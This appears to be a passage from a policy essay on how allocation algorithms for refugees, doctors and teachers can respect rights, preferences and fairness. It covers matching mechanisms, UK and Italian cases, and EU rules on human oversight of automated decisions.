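In *Rights and Agency* (1982), Sen proposed counting the fulfilment and violation of rights as part of what makes an outcome good or bad. He wanted a theory of rights that considered more than welfare but was less rigid than Nozick's. One of his examples is a woman who breaks into an absent man's room to find out where her friend is, so that she can warn the friend of a racist attack. A strict side constraint forbids the break-in, but Sen's proposal allows it because it violates a minor right to prevent a much worse violation.

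The simplest way to protect personal choice in an allocation algorithm is to subtract a penalty from the total for each forced move. With no penalty, gains to eight people are enough to justify the woman's move. A penalty of 5 raises that number to 21, and a penalty of 100 raises it to 258. A large penalty would lead to far fewer forced moves, but the algorithm would still force one whenever the benefits were large enough. Officials would also have to set the penalty, and a survey could not give them the figure directly.

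In the case of the mob, a council that counted violations would evict one family to save five, because that leaves fewer violations in total. Sen tried to avoid some of these results by letting an outcome's value depend on a person's role in it, so that the council could treat an eviction it carried out as worse than one by the mob. If it counted its own evictions as three times as bad, it would refuse to evict one family to save two, but would still evict one to save five. This is closer to most people's judgements than a plain count, but the family still has no guarantee against eviction.

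### Rights that yield at a threshold

Few people think a right to stay at home should hold whatever the consequences. If a dam is about to burst, officials may carry a man out of his house so that rescuers don't have to risk their lives for him later. Many governments also force some owners to sell their homes to make room for roads and railways. Nozick himself left open whether side constraints could be broken to prevent a moral catastrophe. A threshold view holds that officials may override a right for the sake of total welfare only when enough is at stake.

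For a single move, a threshold of 500 points has the same effect as a penalty of 500, but the effects can differ when a scheme involves many moves. Suppose a ministry plans 1,000 forced moves that each add 1 point to total welfare. A penalty on each move blocks them all, but if the threshold applies to the scheme as a whole, the total gain of 1,000 exceeds it and everyone has to move. An optimiser that can combine moves could exceed such a threshold by planning a larger scheme, so officials would need to apply the threshold to each person separately.

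Small benefits cause a similar problem. Moving one household to straighten a railway might save a million passengers a few seconds each, worth 0.001 points per passenger. The total of 1,000 points exceeds the threshold, though no passenger would notice the gain. A threshold view can avoid this by borrowing from limited aggregation and counting only harms serious enough to compare with losing a home, such as a burst dam but not a slightly slower train. With both restrictions, the right would stop even a perfectly informed optimiser in ordinary cases, because better forecasts can't turn a minor benefit into a serious one.

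Where to set the threshold is a matter of judgement, and any exact figure looks arbitrary. If the limit is 500 points, a gain of 501 justifies a forced move but a gain of 499 doesn't. Courts often avoid fixed figures. In *Dworkin's Theory of Rights in the Age of Proportionality*, Möller contrasts the idea of rights as trumps with proportionality, the dominant approach today, which allows rights to be balanced against other interests. The proportionality test resembles the one for indirect discrimination in the Danish cases, and both require a measure to be necessary, but under proportionality judges usually also ask whether the benefit justifies the burden on the person.

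The question about necessity is the hardest to settle with an optimiser, because it concerns options that may not be in the program. Software that assigns 1,000 households to 1,000 homes can find the best assignment, but it can't show that a grant for moving costs would have persuaded enough people to move willingly unless someone has included the grant among the choices.

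## Writing rights and preferences into the algorithm

A government that accepts limits on what its optimiser may do to people has to write them into the program, either as penalties or as constraints. The earlier example of three refugees, Ana, Ben and Carl, shows how the two differ. South gave each of them their lowest chance of a job, but somebody had to go there. The table gives the best total for each choice of who goes.

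| Who goes to South | Where the other two go | Expected jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Carl | Ben to North, Ana to Centre | 1.80 |
| Ana | Ben to North, Carl to Centre | 1.70 |
| Ben | Ana to North, Carl to Centre | 1.60 |

Suppose Carl refuses to go to South and the other two don't object. If the program subtracts a penalty for overriding a refusal, sending Carl there scores 1.80 minus the penalty, and the best alternative scores 1.70. The penalty therefore keeps him out of South only if it is larger than 0.10. A constraint against overriding refusals keeps him out however large the gain from sending him there.

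A penalty can also stop working when the predictions change, even if nobody lowers it. Suppose new data raise Ana's predicted chance in Centre from 0.75 to 0.95. Sending Carl to South now gives a total of 2.00, while the best alternative is still 1.70. A penalty of 0.20, twice what he needed before, no longer protects him. The Swiss authorities retrained GeoMatch's models roughly every quarter, so officials relying on penalties would have to check them that often too.

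The constraint works like one of Nozick's side constraints, but the burden falls on Ana, who takes Carl's place in South. If she also refuses South, Ben has to go. If all three refuse, no permitted assignment places everyone. An optimiser that is allowed to leave one person out will leave out Carl, because Ana and Ben have the highest total of any pair. Carl then has no place, when without the veto he would at least have had South.

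A right to refuse is more useful when there are spare places. A second place in North would let Ana and Ben both go there and Carl go to Centre, for a total of 2.10, and nobody would have to go to South. The government could also offer money or better housing in South until someone volunteered, which would shift the burden from one refugee to taxpayers.

If neither is possible, the agency can draw lots to decide who goes to South and then place the other two as well as it can. The expected total is 1.70, only 0.10 below the maximum. Ana's chance of a job becomes 0.65, Ben's 0.53 and Carl's 0.52. A completely random assignment would give them 0.65, 0.40 and 0.50, so the draw leaves nobody with a lower chance. It still overrides the refusal of whoever is sent to South, but all three face the same risk of being sent there.

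### Letting people rank the places

A veto records only what a person won't accept. The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a method in 1962, called deferred acceptance, that uses full rankings:

1. Each person applies to the place they like best.
2. Each place provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest.
3. Anyone without a place applies to the next one on their list. A place can drop someone it was keeping if an applicant with higher priority arrives.
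4. When there are no more rejections, the provisional places become final.

Applicants can't gain by misreporting their rankings. Someone rejected by her first choice loses nothing by having asked for it, because she can still displace people with lower priority at her second choice.

If every place uses the same order of priority, the method gives the same result as letting people choose in that order. Suppose the three refugees want whichever place offers them the best chance of a job. Ana and Ben then rank North first, Centre second and South third, while Carl puts Centre ahead of North. Letting them choose in turn gives an average total of 1.64 over all six possible orders, compared with 1.55 for random assignment and 1.80 for the optimiser. Free choice in a random order therefore achieves more than a third of the optimiser's gain over random assignment without any model, provided that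 people know where they would do well.

Two German pilot projects, Match'In and Re:Match, also take refugees' own answers into account. Match'In compares what refugees say about their needs, skills and wishes with profiles of municipalities in participating federal states. Re:Match used a similar approach to move people from Poland to German towns after they had fled Ukraine. Unlike GeoMatch, neither maximises predicted employment. A questionnaire can record things that the Swiss register leaves out, such as a person's trade, but people can also answer it strategically, as Strasser Ceballos and Kern warned. A close match doesn't show that people do better afterwards. Testing that would require comparing them with similar refugees whom officials placed in the usual way.

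### Preferences with a minimum average

An agency may want to respect people's rankings without giving up too many jobs. *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching* (Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller, 2019) proposed a compromise. The planner sets the lowest average outcome it will accept, and the mechanism then assigns people according to their preferences, subject to that minimum. For refugees, the outcome is the predicted chance of employment. In a second application, for children starting school, the outcome is test scores.

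In the three-person example, people choose in turn, but each person can choose a place only if the people after them can still be assigned in a way that reaches the minimum. The table shows the results when Ana chooses first, Ben second and Carl third.

| Minimum average | Ana | Ben | Carl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | North | Centre | South | 1.45 |
| 0.50 | North | South | Centre | 1.60 |
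| 0.55 | Centre | North | South | 1.80 |

With a minimum of 0.50, the total must be at least 1.50. Ana can take North, because sending Carl to Centre and Ben to South would bring the total to 1.60. Ben chooses next and would like Centre, but that would leave the total at 1.45, so he has to go to South. With a minimum of 0.55, Ana cannot take North even though she chooses first, because no assignment that puts her there reaches the required 1.65.

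Acharya and colleagues guarantee that the mechanism is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can get a better place by misreporting their preferences. In the example, the predictions and Ana's choice determine which places are open to Ben, and his own ranking only determines which of those he gets. They also guarantee that the mechanism is efficient among assignments that meet the minimum, meaning that no other such assignment would give one person a place they prefer without giving someone else a place they like less.

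Neither guarantee protects Ben from being sent to South. He was ahead of Carl in the queue and lost Centre because Carl had better job prospects there. The minimum applies to the group's average, so meeting it can mean overriding any one person's wishes. Someone who knew how the model worked might also gain by misreporting the details it uses, such as her native language, since strategy-proofness covers only the rankings. But under this mechanism the government must state how much employment it wants to secure before it lets people choose. People choose in turn if there is no minimum, and have almost no choice if the minimum is set at the highest achievable average.

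### How the UK places new doctors

British medical graduates begin work in the Foundation Programme, a two-year post in one of 18 regional "foundation schools". The UK Foundation Programme Office (UKFPO) assigned 10,810 of them in March 2026. It uses graduates' preferences without predicting how well anyone will do, and it publishes the results, so the allocation is a useful large-scale test of preference-based matching.

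Until 2023, applicants competed on their performance at medical school and a test of judgement in workplace situations. According to BMA's *Foundation programme allocation system survey*, from the doctors' union, about two-thirds of the medical students who responded to a consultation supported changing the system. Since 2024 the UKFPO has used "preference informed allocation". Applicants rank the schools, and once the ranking closes, a computer generates a rank for each applicant that takes no account of performance at medical school. UKFPO's *Allocation to a Foundation School* describes two passes through the list:

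1. In the first pass, the algorithm considers only first choices. It goes down the list in rank order and gives each applicant their first choice if a place is left. If not, it skips them.
2. In the second pass, it returns to the top and gives each applicant who is still without a place the highest school on their list that has room.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl are ranked in that order and have the same preferences as before. In the first pass, Ana gets North, the algorithm skips Ben because North is full, and Carl gets Centre. Ben then gets South in the second pass. Two people get their first choice, whereas only one would have if they had chosen in turn. But Ben gets his last choice despite ranking above Carl, and he would have got Centre if he had listed it first.

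The first-pass rule suits a system that the UKFPO describes as "designed to give as many applicants as possible their first choice". The UKFPO's *Comparison of Foundation Programme allocation results* (2026) gives the results before and after the change.

| School received | 2023 (old system) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 71.0% | 75.4% | 83.8% | 82.3% |
| One of top two | 85.6% | 82.9% | 88.5% | 88.3% |
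| One of top five | 95.0% | 92.4% | 95.2% | 94.9% |

In the first year of the new system, more applicants got their first choice but fewer got one of their top two or top five. The two passes would be expected to produce this result, since an applicant like Ben can lose his second choice to someone with a worse rank. But the change isn't conclusive evidence of their effect, because applicants' preferences also vary from year to year. *Frustration as 25% of medical students not allocated first choice foundation school*, a statement from the Doctors' Association UK, put the number of applicants placed outside their top five in 2024 at 740.

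The share of applicants who get their first choice depends mostly on which places they ask for. UKFPO's *UKFP First preference ratios 2023* (2025) lists 2,200 first choices for 1,238 places in London in 2025, but only 171 for 446 places in West Midlands North. Across all 18 schools, at most 8,937 of the 10,638 first choices (84.0 per cent) could have been met, and 83.8 per cent were. No algorithm could have raised that share noticeably unless applicants had wanted different places or said that they did.

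### Complaints about the doctors' system

Peter Prinsley, a Labour MP and surgeon, thinks many applicants list the schools they believe they can get instead of the ones they want. He said this in a debate that Parallel Parliament's *Junior Doctors’ Foundation Programme* (2026) republishes from the official record. If he is right, a high first-choice rate partly measures how cautious applicants are.

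In 2025, a student could do better by ranking schools cautiously. After the UKFPO had settled some cases in advance, London had 2.07 first choices for each remaining place, and Severn, the school for the Bristol area, had 1.24. Someone who listed London first had about a 48 per cent chance of getting it, compared with about 81 per cent for someone who listed Severn first. Severn filled up in the first pass, so nobody who missed London could fall back on it. Suppose a student values London at 10, Severn at 9 and anywhere else at 3. Listing London first is worth 6.4 on average and listing Severn first is worth 7.8, so she should list Severn first even though she prefers London.

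Students who choose in turn would have no reason to do this. If the UKFPO used a single pass, it would probably report that fewer students got their first choice, but the lists would be a better guide to where doctors want to work. The UKFPO can't tell from the present lists how many students would prefer somewhere else.

Prinsley also criticised a "crazy foundation lottery" that sends a doctor from Norwich to Belfast and another from Belfast to Norwich. On the 2025 figures, this couldn't have happened to anyone who put their home region first, because East of England and Northern Ireland both had more places than first choices. His complaint is stronger for students from London. It also applies within regions, because some foundation schools cover whole countries, so a doctor can get her first choice and still work far from home.

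Couples can ask for a joint placement, but the algorithm uses the worse of their two ranks. If ranks are random and a single applicant has a 48 per cent chance of London, a couple's worse rank is good enough for London only about 23 per cent of the time. Their better rank would be good enough about 73 per cent of the time, but using it would be unfair to everyone else. The office could instead generate one rank for each couple, giving them roughly the same chance as a single applicant. If no school has two places left for a couple, the system breaks the link and reruns the allocation for all applicants.

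The same rank also decides which group of hospitals and which jobs a doctor gets within her school, so a bad rank affects every stage. The BMA has campaigned for "re-ranking" and for modelling of better algorithms. If a second, independent draw decided the later stages, only 1 per cent of applicants would be in the bottom tenth throughout, instead of 10 per cent. Applicants never see their rank, so they can't check whether bad luck or an error explains their result.

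Prinsley's deeper objection is that random treatment isn't fair, because fairness takes account of merit and need. But he accepts that the old test disadvantaged ethnic minority candidates, and a lottery does at least give equal chances to people whose claims are equal. He would let medical schools arrange the first year for their own graduates, since the schools know who has caring duties or health problems. That might suit most students, but it would give the schools a lot of discretion. Areas that few people choose first, such as West Midlands North, would also still need doctors.

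According to the BMA, the government has committed to reviewing the process in 2026. But UKFPO's *Allocation to the 2027 Foundation Programme* confirms that the next intake will go through the same two passes.

### Putting one group first

The main recent change, made by the Medical Training (Prioritisation) Act 2026, affects who gets a post at all. The Act puts some applicants, including graduates from the UK and Ireland, ahead of others, as a minister explained in a written answer reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Medicine* (2026). UKFPO's *2026 Foundation Programme Allocation* reports that all 10,810 people placed in March came from the priority group, while 738 others went on a reserve list. The published first-choice rate of 82 per cent excludes those 738. Counting them as not getting their first choice lowers the rate to 77 per cent. When the final round ended in August, 188 applicants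 still had no post, according to UKFPO's *UKFP 2026 Reserve Allocation Update* (2026).

The UKFPO illustrates the rule with 1,000 priority applicants and 500 others. If there are 1,200 posts, everyone in the priority group gets one, and the 200 others with the best ranks get the rest. The other applicants' chance of a post is therefore 40 per cent. With 1,100 posts it would be 20 per cent, and with 1,000 it would be zero. The priority group is certain of a post in all three cases, so only the other applicants lose posts when the number is cut.

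*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares this kind of strict ranking with a weighted rule, which reserves a share of the resource for each group. If 1,000 posts were available and a tenth went to the second group, its members would have a 20 per cent chance of getting one, and members of the priority group a 90 per cent chance. The weighted rule never shuts a group out, but it turns away some people whom the government wanted to put first.

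A rule that gives one group priority can indirectly favour another. Moon and Guha use October 2024 figures from homeless shelters in a large North American city, and suppose that families get housing before single adults. If there is permanent housing for only 5 per cent of the shelter population, 5.5 per cent of refugees would get it, compared with 4.4 per cent of other people, because refugees are more likely to be in shelters with their families.

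The gap is about one percentage point, which an official might consider small, but in relative terms a refugee's chance is 26 per cent higher. Under a weighted rule that gives 70 per cent of the housing to families and 30 per cent to single adults, her advantage falls to 13 per cent. The relative gap can be much larger when one group gets almost nothing. If 40 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another receive help, the first group's chance is 40 times as high. If one more person in every hundred in each group receives help, the absolute gap stays at 39 percentage points but the ratio falls to about 20.

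These differences don't show that putting families first is wrong, and Moon and Guha say they don't want to discredit prioritisation. If children suffer most in shelters, a city could reasonably accept the side effect for refugees and others. But testing whether the algorithm treats refugees and non-refugees alike within each category wouldn't reveal the gap, because in Moon and Guha's model everyone in a category has the same chance and the gap comes entirely from the order of the categories. To find it, a city has to compare each group's results before adopting the rule, using the amount of housing it expects to have.

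### What a fairness constraint costs

A government can also limit how differently the algorithm treats similar people. En, Faenza and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Online Resource Allocation*, give an example with two cities and two equal groups of refugees. The first group has a 70 per cent chance of a job in the better city and 30 per cent in the other. The second group's chances are 69 and 31 per cent. If each city has room for half the refugees, an optimiser sends the whole first group to the better city and the second group to the worse one. The first group then has a 70 per cent chance of work and the second 31 per cent, although their prospects were almost the same.

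The constraint applies to any two people who arrive in the same batch:

γ × (difference in their expected outcomes) ≤ distance between them

The distance measures how different the two people are, and must be at least as large as the biggest gap between their predicted chances of work in any one place. The number γ sets how strict the rule is. In the example the distance is 0.01, so with γ = 1 their expected chances of work may differ by at most one percentage point. Giving everyone a roughly even chance of each city satisfies the rule. For 5,000 refugees, this lowers the expected number of jobs from 2,525 to about 2,501, a loss of about 1 per cent.

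En and colleagues tested the rule on survey data from 3,674 refugee families at six sites in Kenya, Uganda and Ethiopia. A model predicted each family's chance of employment at every site, and the algorithm reassigned the families within capacities based on each site's actual share of the sample. The table shows how much each version of the rule reduced predicted employment, compared with the same kind of allocation without the rule.

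| Strictness (γ) | Loss if all families are known in advance | Loss if families arrive in 50 batches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 26.3% | 24.7% |

In the first column, moderate fairness appears to cause almost no loss, but the second column is more relevant to agencies because they usually have to place people as they arrive. Part of the loss in the second column may come from a simplification in the algorithm, which runs a lottery for each batch and leaves people without a place if the result would exceed capacity. A real agency could find them another site. All the figures are model predictions, with the same risk of error as any other backtest.

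Without the constraint, about a quarter of the pairs that the researchers compared broke the rule at γ = 1, and a significant number of families had almost no chance of work. The fair algorithm avoided the worst of these outcomes, while average and median employment stayed similar. A ministry that cares about the worst-off might accept an 8 per cent loss to avoid such outcomes.

Stricter versions are harder to defend because they can hold people back without helping anyone. Suppose one person is certain to find work in any town, another has a 50 per cent chance in any town, and the distance between them is 0.5. At γ = 2, their expected outcomes can differ by at most 0.25. No town would raise the second person's chance, so the algorithm can comply only by giving the first person a one-in-four risk of having no place, which lowers their chance of work to 0.75.

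The guarantee has other limits. It covers only people's chances before the lottery, so two nearly identical families can still end up in very different places. It also applies only within a batch, so a family that arrives a week later has no claim to similar treatment.

### Language models as allocators

Experiments give little reason to trust a large language model if a ministry simply asks it to allocate things fairly. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested four models, now outdated, on small problems that involved dividing goods among several people. In one problem, 32.6 per cent of human participants chose the division that left everyone equally well off. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did. When given a list of possible divisions instead, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually picked the equal one, so an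 official's phrasing could change who got what. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 20 models handed out tasks to 12 smaller models, which stood in for people who wanted work. Most favoured productivity over equality. On a score that combined the two, random assignment beat 15 of the 20, and a simple rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest beat them all. More recent models don't necessarily agree with people either. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether their own share of a treasure was acceptable, which is a different task from allocating things to others. Their answers matched those of human participants 55 to 67 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model, did worse than a much smaller one. It would be safer to use a language model to turn people's written wishes into rankings, which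 those people could check before a published rule assigned the places.

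## What the law requires of human oversight

A written rule gives little protection if nobody can tell whether the software follows it. In 2015 an Italian law set out how the education ministry should match newly hired teachers to posts across the country, and the ministry left the matching to software. Some teachers got posts that seemed to contradict the law, and the ministry couldn't explain why. The teachers went to court, and the judges developed principles that now apply generally to algorithms used by Italian public bodies.

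### How Italy assigned its teachers

Law 107 of 2015 authorised an extraordinary round of permanent hiring from existing ranked lists. Candidates ranked all of Italy's provinces by preference, and the software was supposed to try each person's provinces in that order until it found a post. Shortly before the results, a newspaper report by Intravaia (2015), *Prof neoassunti, così funziona il "cervellone" che assegna le cattedre*, warned that teachers in the South might have to move to another region because there were many candidates and few posts there.

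The ministry filled the posts in two phases. Phase B covered vacancies that ordinary recruitment had left open, and phase C, a few weeks later, covered newly created posts. The Council of State (Consiglio di Stato), Italy's highest administrative court, heard an appeal by upper-secondary teachers from the Bari list. Its judgment, *Cons. Stato Sez. VI, Sent., 08-04-2019, n. 2270* (2019), records their complaint that phase B sent them to distant provinces, to teach in lower-secondary schools and in subjects they had never taught. Colleagues ranked below them waited for phase C and got posts in their home province and chosen subject.

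The two phases could have produced this result even if the software followed its instructions perfectly. Suppose Elena ranks above Marco and both want Bari. In phase B the only vacancy is in Milan, so Elena goes there. Phase C then creates a post in Bari, which goes to Marco because Elena already has a job. The judges never established whether this was the explanation, because they couldn't find out how the algorithm had assigned the posts.

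In August 2017 the court ordered the ministry to reconsider the teachers' cases and offer them suitable local posts in order of rank. The regional school office corrected the assignments in August 2018, three years after the hiring round.

### The Council of State's three requirements

In its April 2019 decision, the Council of State said that public bodies should generally be encouraged to use software for large numbers of standard applications with objective criteria, because it is fast and removes the risk of a careless or dishonest official. But the court treated an algorithm as an administrative rule that people have written in another language. Citizens must therefore be able to learn, in terms that they and a judge can follow, who wrote it, how they developed it, what data it uses and which priorities it applies. Judges must be able to review all of this as fully as they would review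 an official's decision. The court ruled that the procedure was invalid simply because it was impossible to understand how the ministry had assigned the posts.

In December 2019 the same court decided a second case, *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), about a national round of transfers in 2016. Teachers hired in phase C complained that the software had moved them to distant provinces even though there were posts in the provinces they had chosen. The ministry replied that the algorithm was only its own instructions in mathematical form. The judges said the ministry needed to prove this but had only assumed it. They also rejected the argument that software suppliers could keep their methods confidential, because a company that supplies a tool for public decisions accepts the transparency those decisions require.

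The judges set out three principles, which they drew largely from EU data protection law:

- **Knowability.** People have a right to know that an automated process is making a decision about them, and to receive meaningful information about its logic.
- **Non-exclusivity.** The algorithm must not be the only decision-maker. A person must be able to check its decision and either confirm or reject it.
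- **Non-discrimination.** The authority must correct inaccurate data, reduce the risk of errors and prevent discriminatory effects, for example on grounds of ethnic origin, religion or health.

The requirement of human involvement is hard to reconcile with the court's praise, in both judgments, for procedures that lead directly to a final decision. The most plausible reading is that an official must be able to examine and overturn any placement but doesn't have to approve each one. In *Italy*, a survey of Italian law on automated decisions, Galetta and D'Ancona suggest that an authority may need a particular person who can explain the algorithm. If that person understands it, she can reasonably confirm or reject its results.

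The lower court in the 2016 transfer case had gone further and held that the ministry broke the law by handing the whole procedure to a computer. The Council of State upheld the result but not that reasoning. It dismissed comparisons with Orwell and allowed algorithms even where officials have discretion. Allowing them there matters for welfare-maximising systems, because estimating how well someone will do in a town involves far more judgement than sorting teachers by points.

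Parliament has since written versions of these principles into law. According to Galetta and D'Ancona, the 2023 Public Contracts Code applies all three to public procurement, and a 2025 law on artificial intelligence allows AI only to support public officials, who remain solely responsible for their decisions. Italy still has no legal definition of an automated administrative decision.

### Substitute teachers

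Access to the software remained difficult in practice. A regional court recognised a right of access to a teacher-transfer algorithm as early as 2017, Fasano notes in *Le decisioni automatizzate nella pubblica amministrazione*. Yet when the teachers' union Gilda asked to examine the system that later assigned substitute teachers, the ministry didn't hand over what the union needed for a full technical analysis, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The algorithm that blew up Italy’s school system*. The system affects many people, since one in five of Italy's 907,929 teachers had a short-term contract in 2020–21.

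Since 2022, software has handled the whole process of assigning substitute teachers to long absences and vacant posts. Teachers list the schools they would accept, and the software fills vacancies in order of points, in several rounds as more posts become free. Suppose Elena has 90 points and lists only school X, Marco has 80 and lists only school Y, and Sara has 70 and lists only X. In the first round the only vacancy is at Y, so Marco gets it. A post at X then becomes free. In cases like this, the software gave the post to Sara because it treated Elena as having dropped out when she hadn't listed every available school.

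AlgorithmWatch presented this as a fault in the software, which didn't restore the full list of candidates before filling the next vacancy. In court the ministry defended it as deliberate, arguing that without the exclusion each assignment would set off others, the process would never end, and the school year couldn't start (Serra 2026, *Sulle conseguenze della mancata indicazione dell'aspirante alla supplenza*). An official who checked every placement against the ministry's instructions would therefore have approved them all.

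Lower courts disagreed about whether the exclusion was lawful. In June 2026 the country's highest civil court, the Corte di Cassazione (2026), ruled that a teacher who leaves a school off her list gives up only that school. The judges found it unreasonable to treat someone as refusing a post that she had asked for. They also rejected the argument about speed, because a computer can easily find the highest-ranked person who wants a newly vacant post. The ministry had used essentially the same rule for four school years and already changed the wording in February 2026.

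Even the corrected rule can favour lower-ranked teachers. If Marco had listed both schools but preferred X, he would still have been assigned Y in the first round, which counts as accepting it, and he couldn't have switched when X became free. If Elena had not been competing for X, Sara would have got it despite having fewer points than Marco. The Corte di Cassazione accepted that assignments must be final so that the procedure can finish. Teachers deciding how many schools to list therefore still have to guess which posts will become available later.

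### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The Council of State based its requirement of human involvement on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects on a person or affect her to a similar degree. A decision about where someone must live or work would normally qualify. People have a right not to be subject to such decisions, with three exceptions:

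- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

When an automated decision relies on the exceptions for contracts or consent, the GDPR guarantees at least the right to have a human intervene, to give one's point of view and to contest the decision. Governments are more likely to rely on the exception for laws that authorise automation. The Council of State cited the basic right without discussing these exceptions, so its own requirement appears to go further than Article 22. The GDPR also sets tighter limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. A placement model that includes nationality and native language could come close to those limits, since together they can reveal ethnicity.

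The word "solely" could make Article 22 easy to avoid, because an authority could have an official click "approve" on every case. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 say a token review isn't enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU Court of Justice addressed a related gap in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score for someone who was then refused a loan. The agency said it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the person would have had no effective remedy, because the bank didn't know how the score worked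 and the agency wouldn't have had to explain it. The judges also said that a law authorising such decisions must guarantee at least the right to obtain human intervention, to be heard and to contest the result.

*SCHUFA* concerned two separate companies and a contract, so it doesn't settle how Article 22 applies to an agency that uses its own software to recommend placements. But the same reasoning would make it hard for the agency to argue that the software only makes recommendations if its officers almost always followed them. The GDPR doesn't govern the Swiss officers who followed 97 per cent of the recommendations they saw, because Switzerland isn't in the EU, but a court in an EU country would probably want to know why officers agreed so often.

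### What an authority must explain

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract for 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. She wanted to know how the credit agency had assessed her. The Court of Justice held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested that it might help to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. If the agency believed that a full answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

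This kind of explanation works better for a credit score than for a place in a joint assignment. In the earlier example of three refugees, the optimiser sent Carl to South. An agency could tell him that he would have gone to Centre if his predicted chance of a job there had been above 0.70 instead of 0.60. That is true, but the 0.70 threshold depends on how Ana would do in Centre and in South. To check it, Carl would need her predictions, which are personal data about her. A regulator could examine both people's records, but Carl might have to trust its finding that the assignment was correct.

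In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be framed as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission's text would permit automated decisions on the same three grounds, and would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The change would probably make little practical difference to an authority that already has a law authorising its system.

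The change has met resistance. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which member states' representatives were due to discuss in February, revised the Commission's proposal. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) says the compromise appears to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. By June 2026 negotiators had agreed on the package's separate amendments to AI law, but the data protection half had gone very differently, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

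### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems as well as individual decisions. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as "high-risk". Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The table lists what an overseer must be able to do, with examples of how this could apply to a refugee placement tool.

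| What the overseer must be able to do | Example in refugee placement |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it isn't working properly | Seeing that models trained before a pandemic no longer predict who finds work |
| Stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checks | Examining a recommendation properly even after hundreds of sensible ones |
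| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that a score of 0.35 is an estimate from past refugees' records |
| Ignore, override or reverse the output | Sending a patient to the town where her doctor works |
| Interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt | Stopping all placements after finding that two towns' records have been swapped |

Article 14 makes human oversight possible and leaves it to the deployer, the body that uses the system, to provide people who can carry it out. It doesn't require a person to approve each recommendation, except in some uses of biometric identification, and it doesn't give the person affected a right to a human decision.

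Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if it poses a serious enough risk. They must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. An office that gives one junior employee a thousand placements a day and no power to change them would breach these duties, even if the software had a working override button.

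Public authorities must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. Under Article 27, they must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must report the results to a regulator. The article doesn't require an authority to abandon a system if the assessment identifies a serious risk.

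Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the protection in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also applies when an official makes the final decision. A refugee could use it to ask whether the officer who placed her considered anything besides the software's recommendation.

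### Which allocation systems are high-risk

The Act lists high-risk uses in an annex, which covers some allocation systems clearly and others less so.

| Use | Status under the 2024 Act |
|---|---|
| Assigning pupils or students to schools and universities | On the list |
| Selecting job applicants, or giving workers tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits | On the list |
| Deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services | On the list, and the Act's preamble mentions housing assistance |
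| Helping officials decide whether someone qualifies for asylum | On the list |
| Recommending a town for someone who already has refugee status | Not named |

A government could argue that a placement tool like GeoMatch isn't high-risk because it doesn't decide who gets asylum or who is eligible for housing. A refugee's lawyer could reply that access to a service includes where the person receives it. The answer may depend on whether the placement also determines the refugee's right to housing or support. If a tool falls under one of the listed uses and profiles people, which includes predicting each person's chance of employment, its provider can't avoid the rules by calling the tool's work preparatory.

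Many allocation algorithms may not count as AI under the Act. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Italian programs that sorted teachers by points and preferences would probably fall outside this definition, as would a lottery. The teachers' cases still matter because the Council of State's principles apply to public algorithms whether or not they learn from data.

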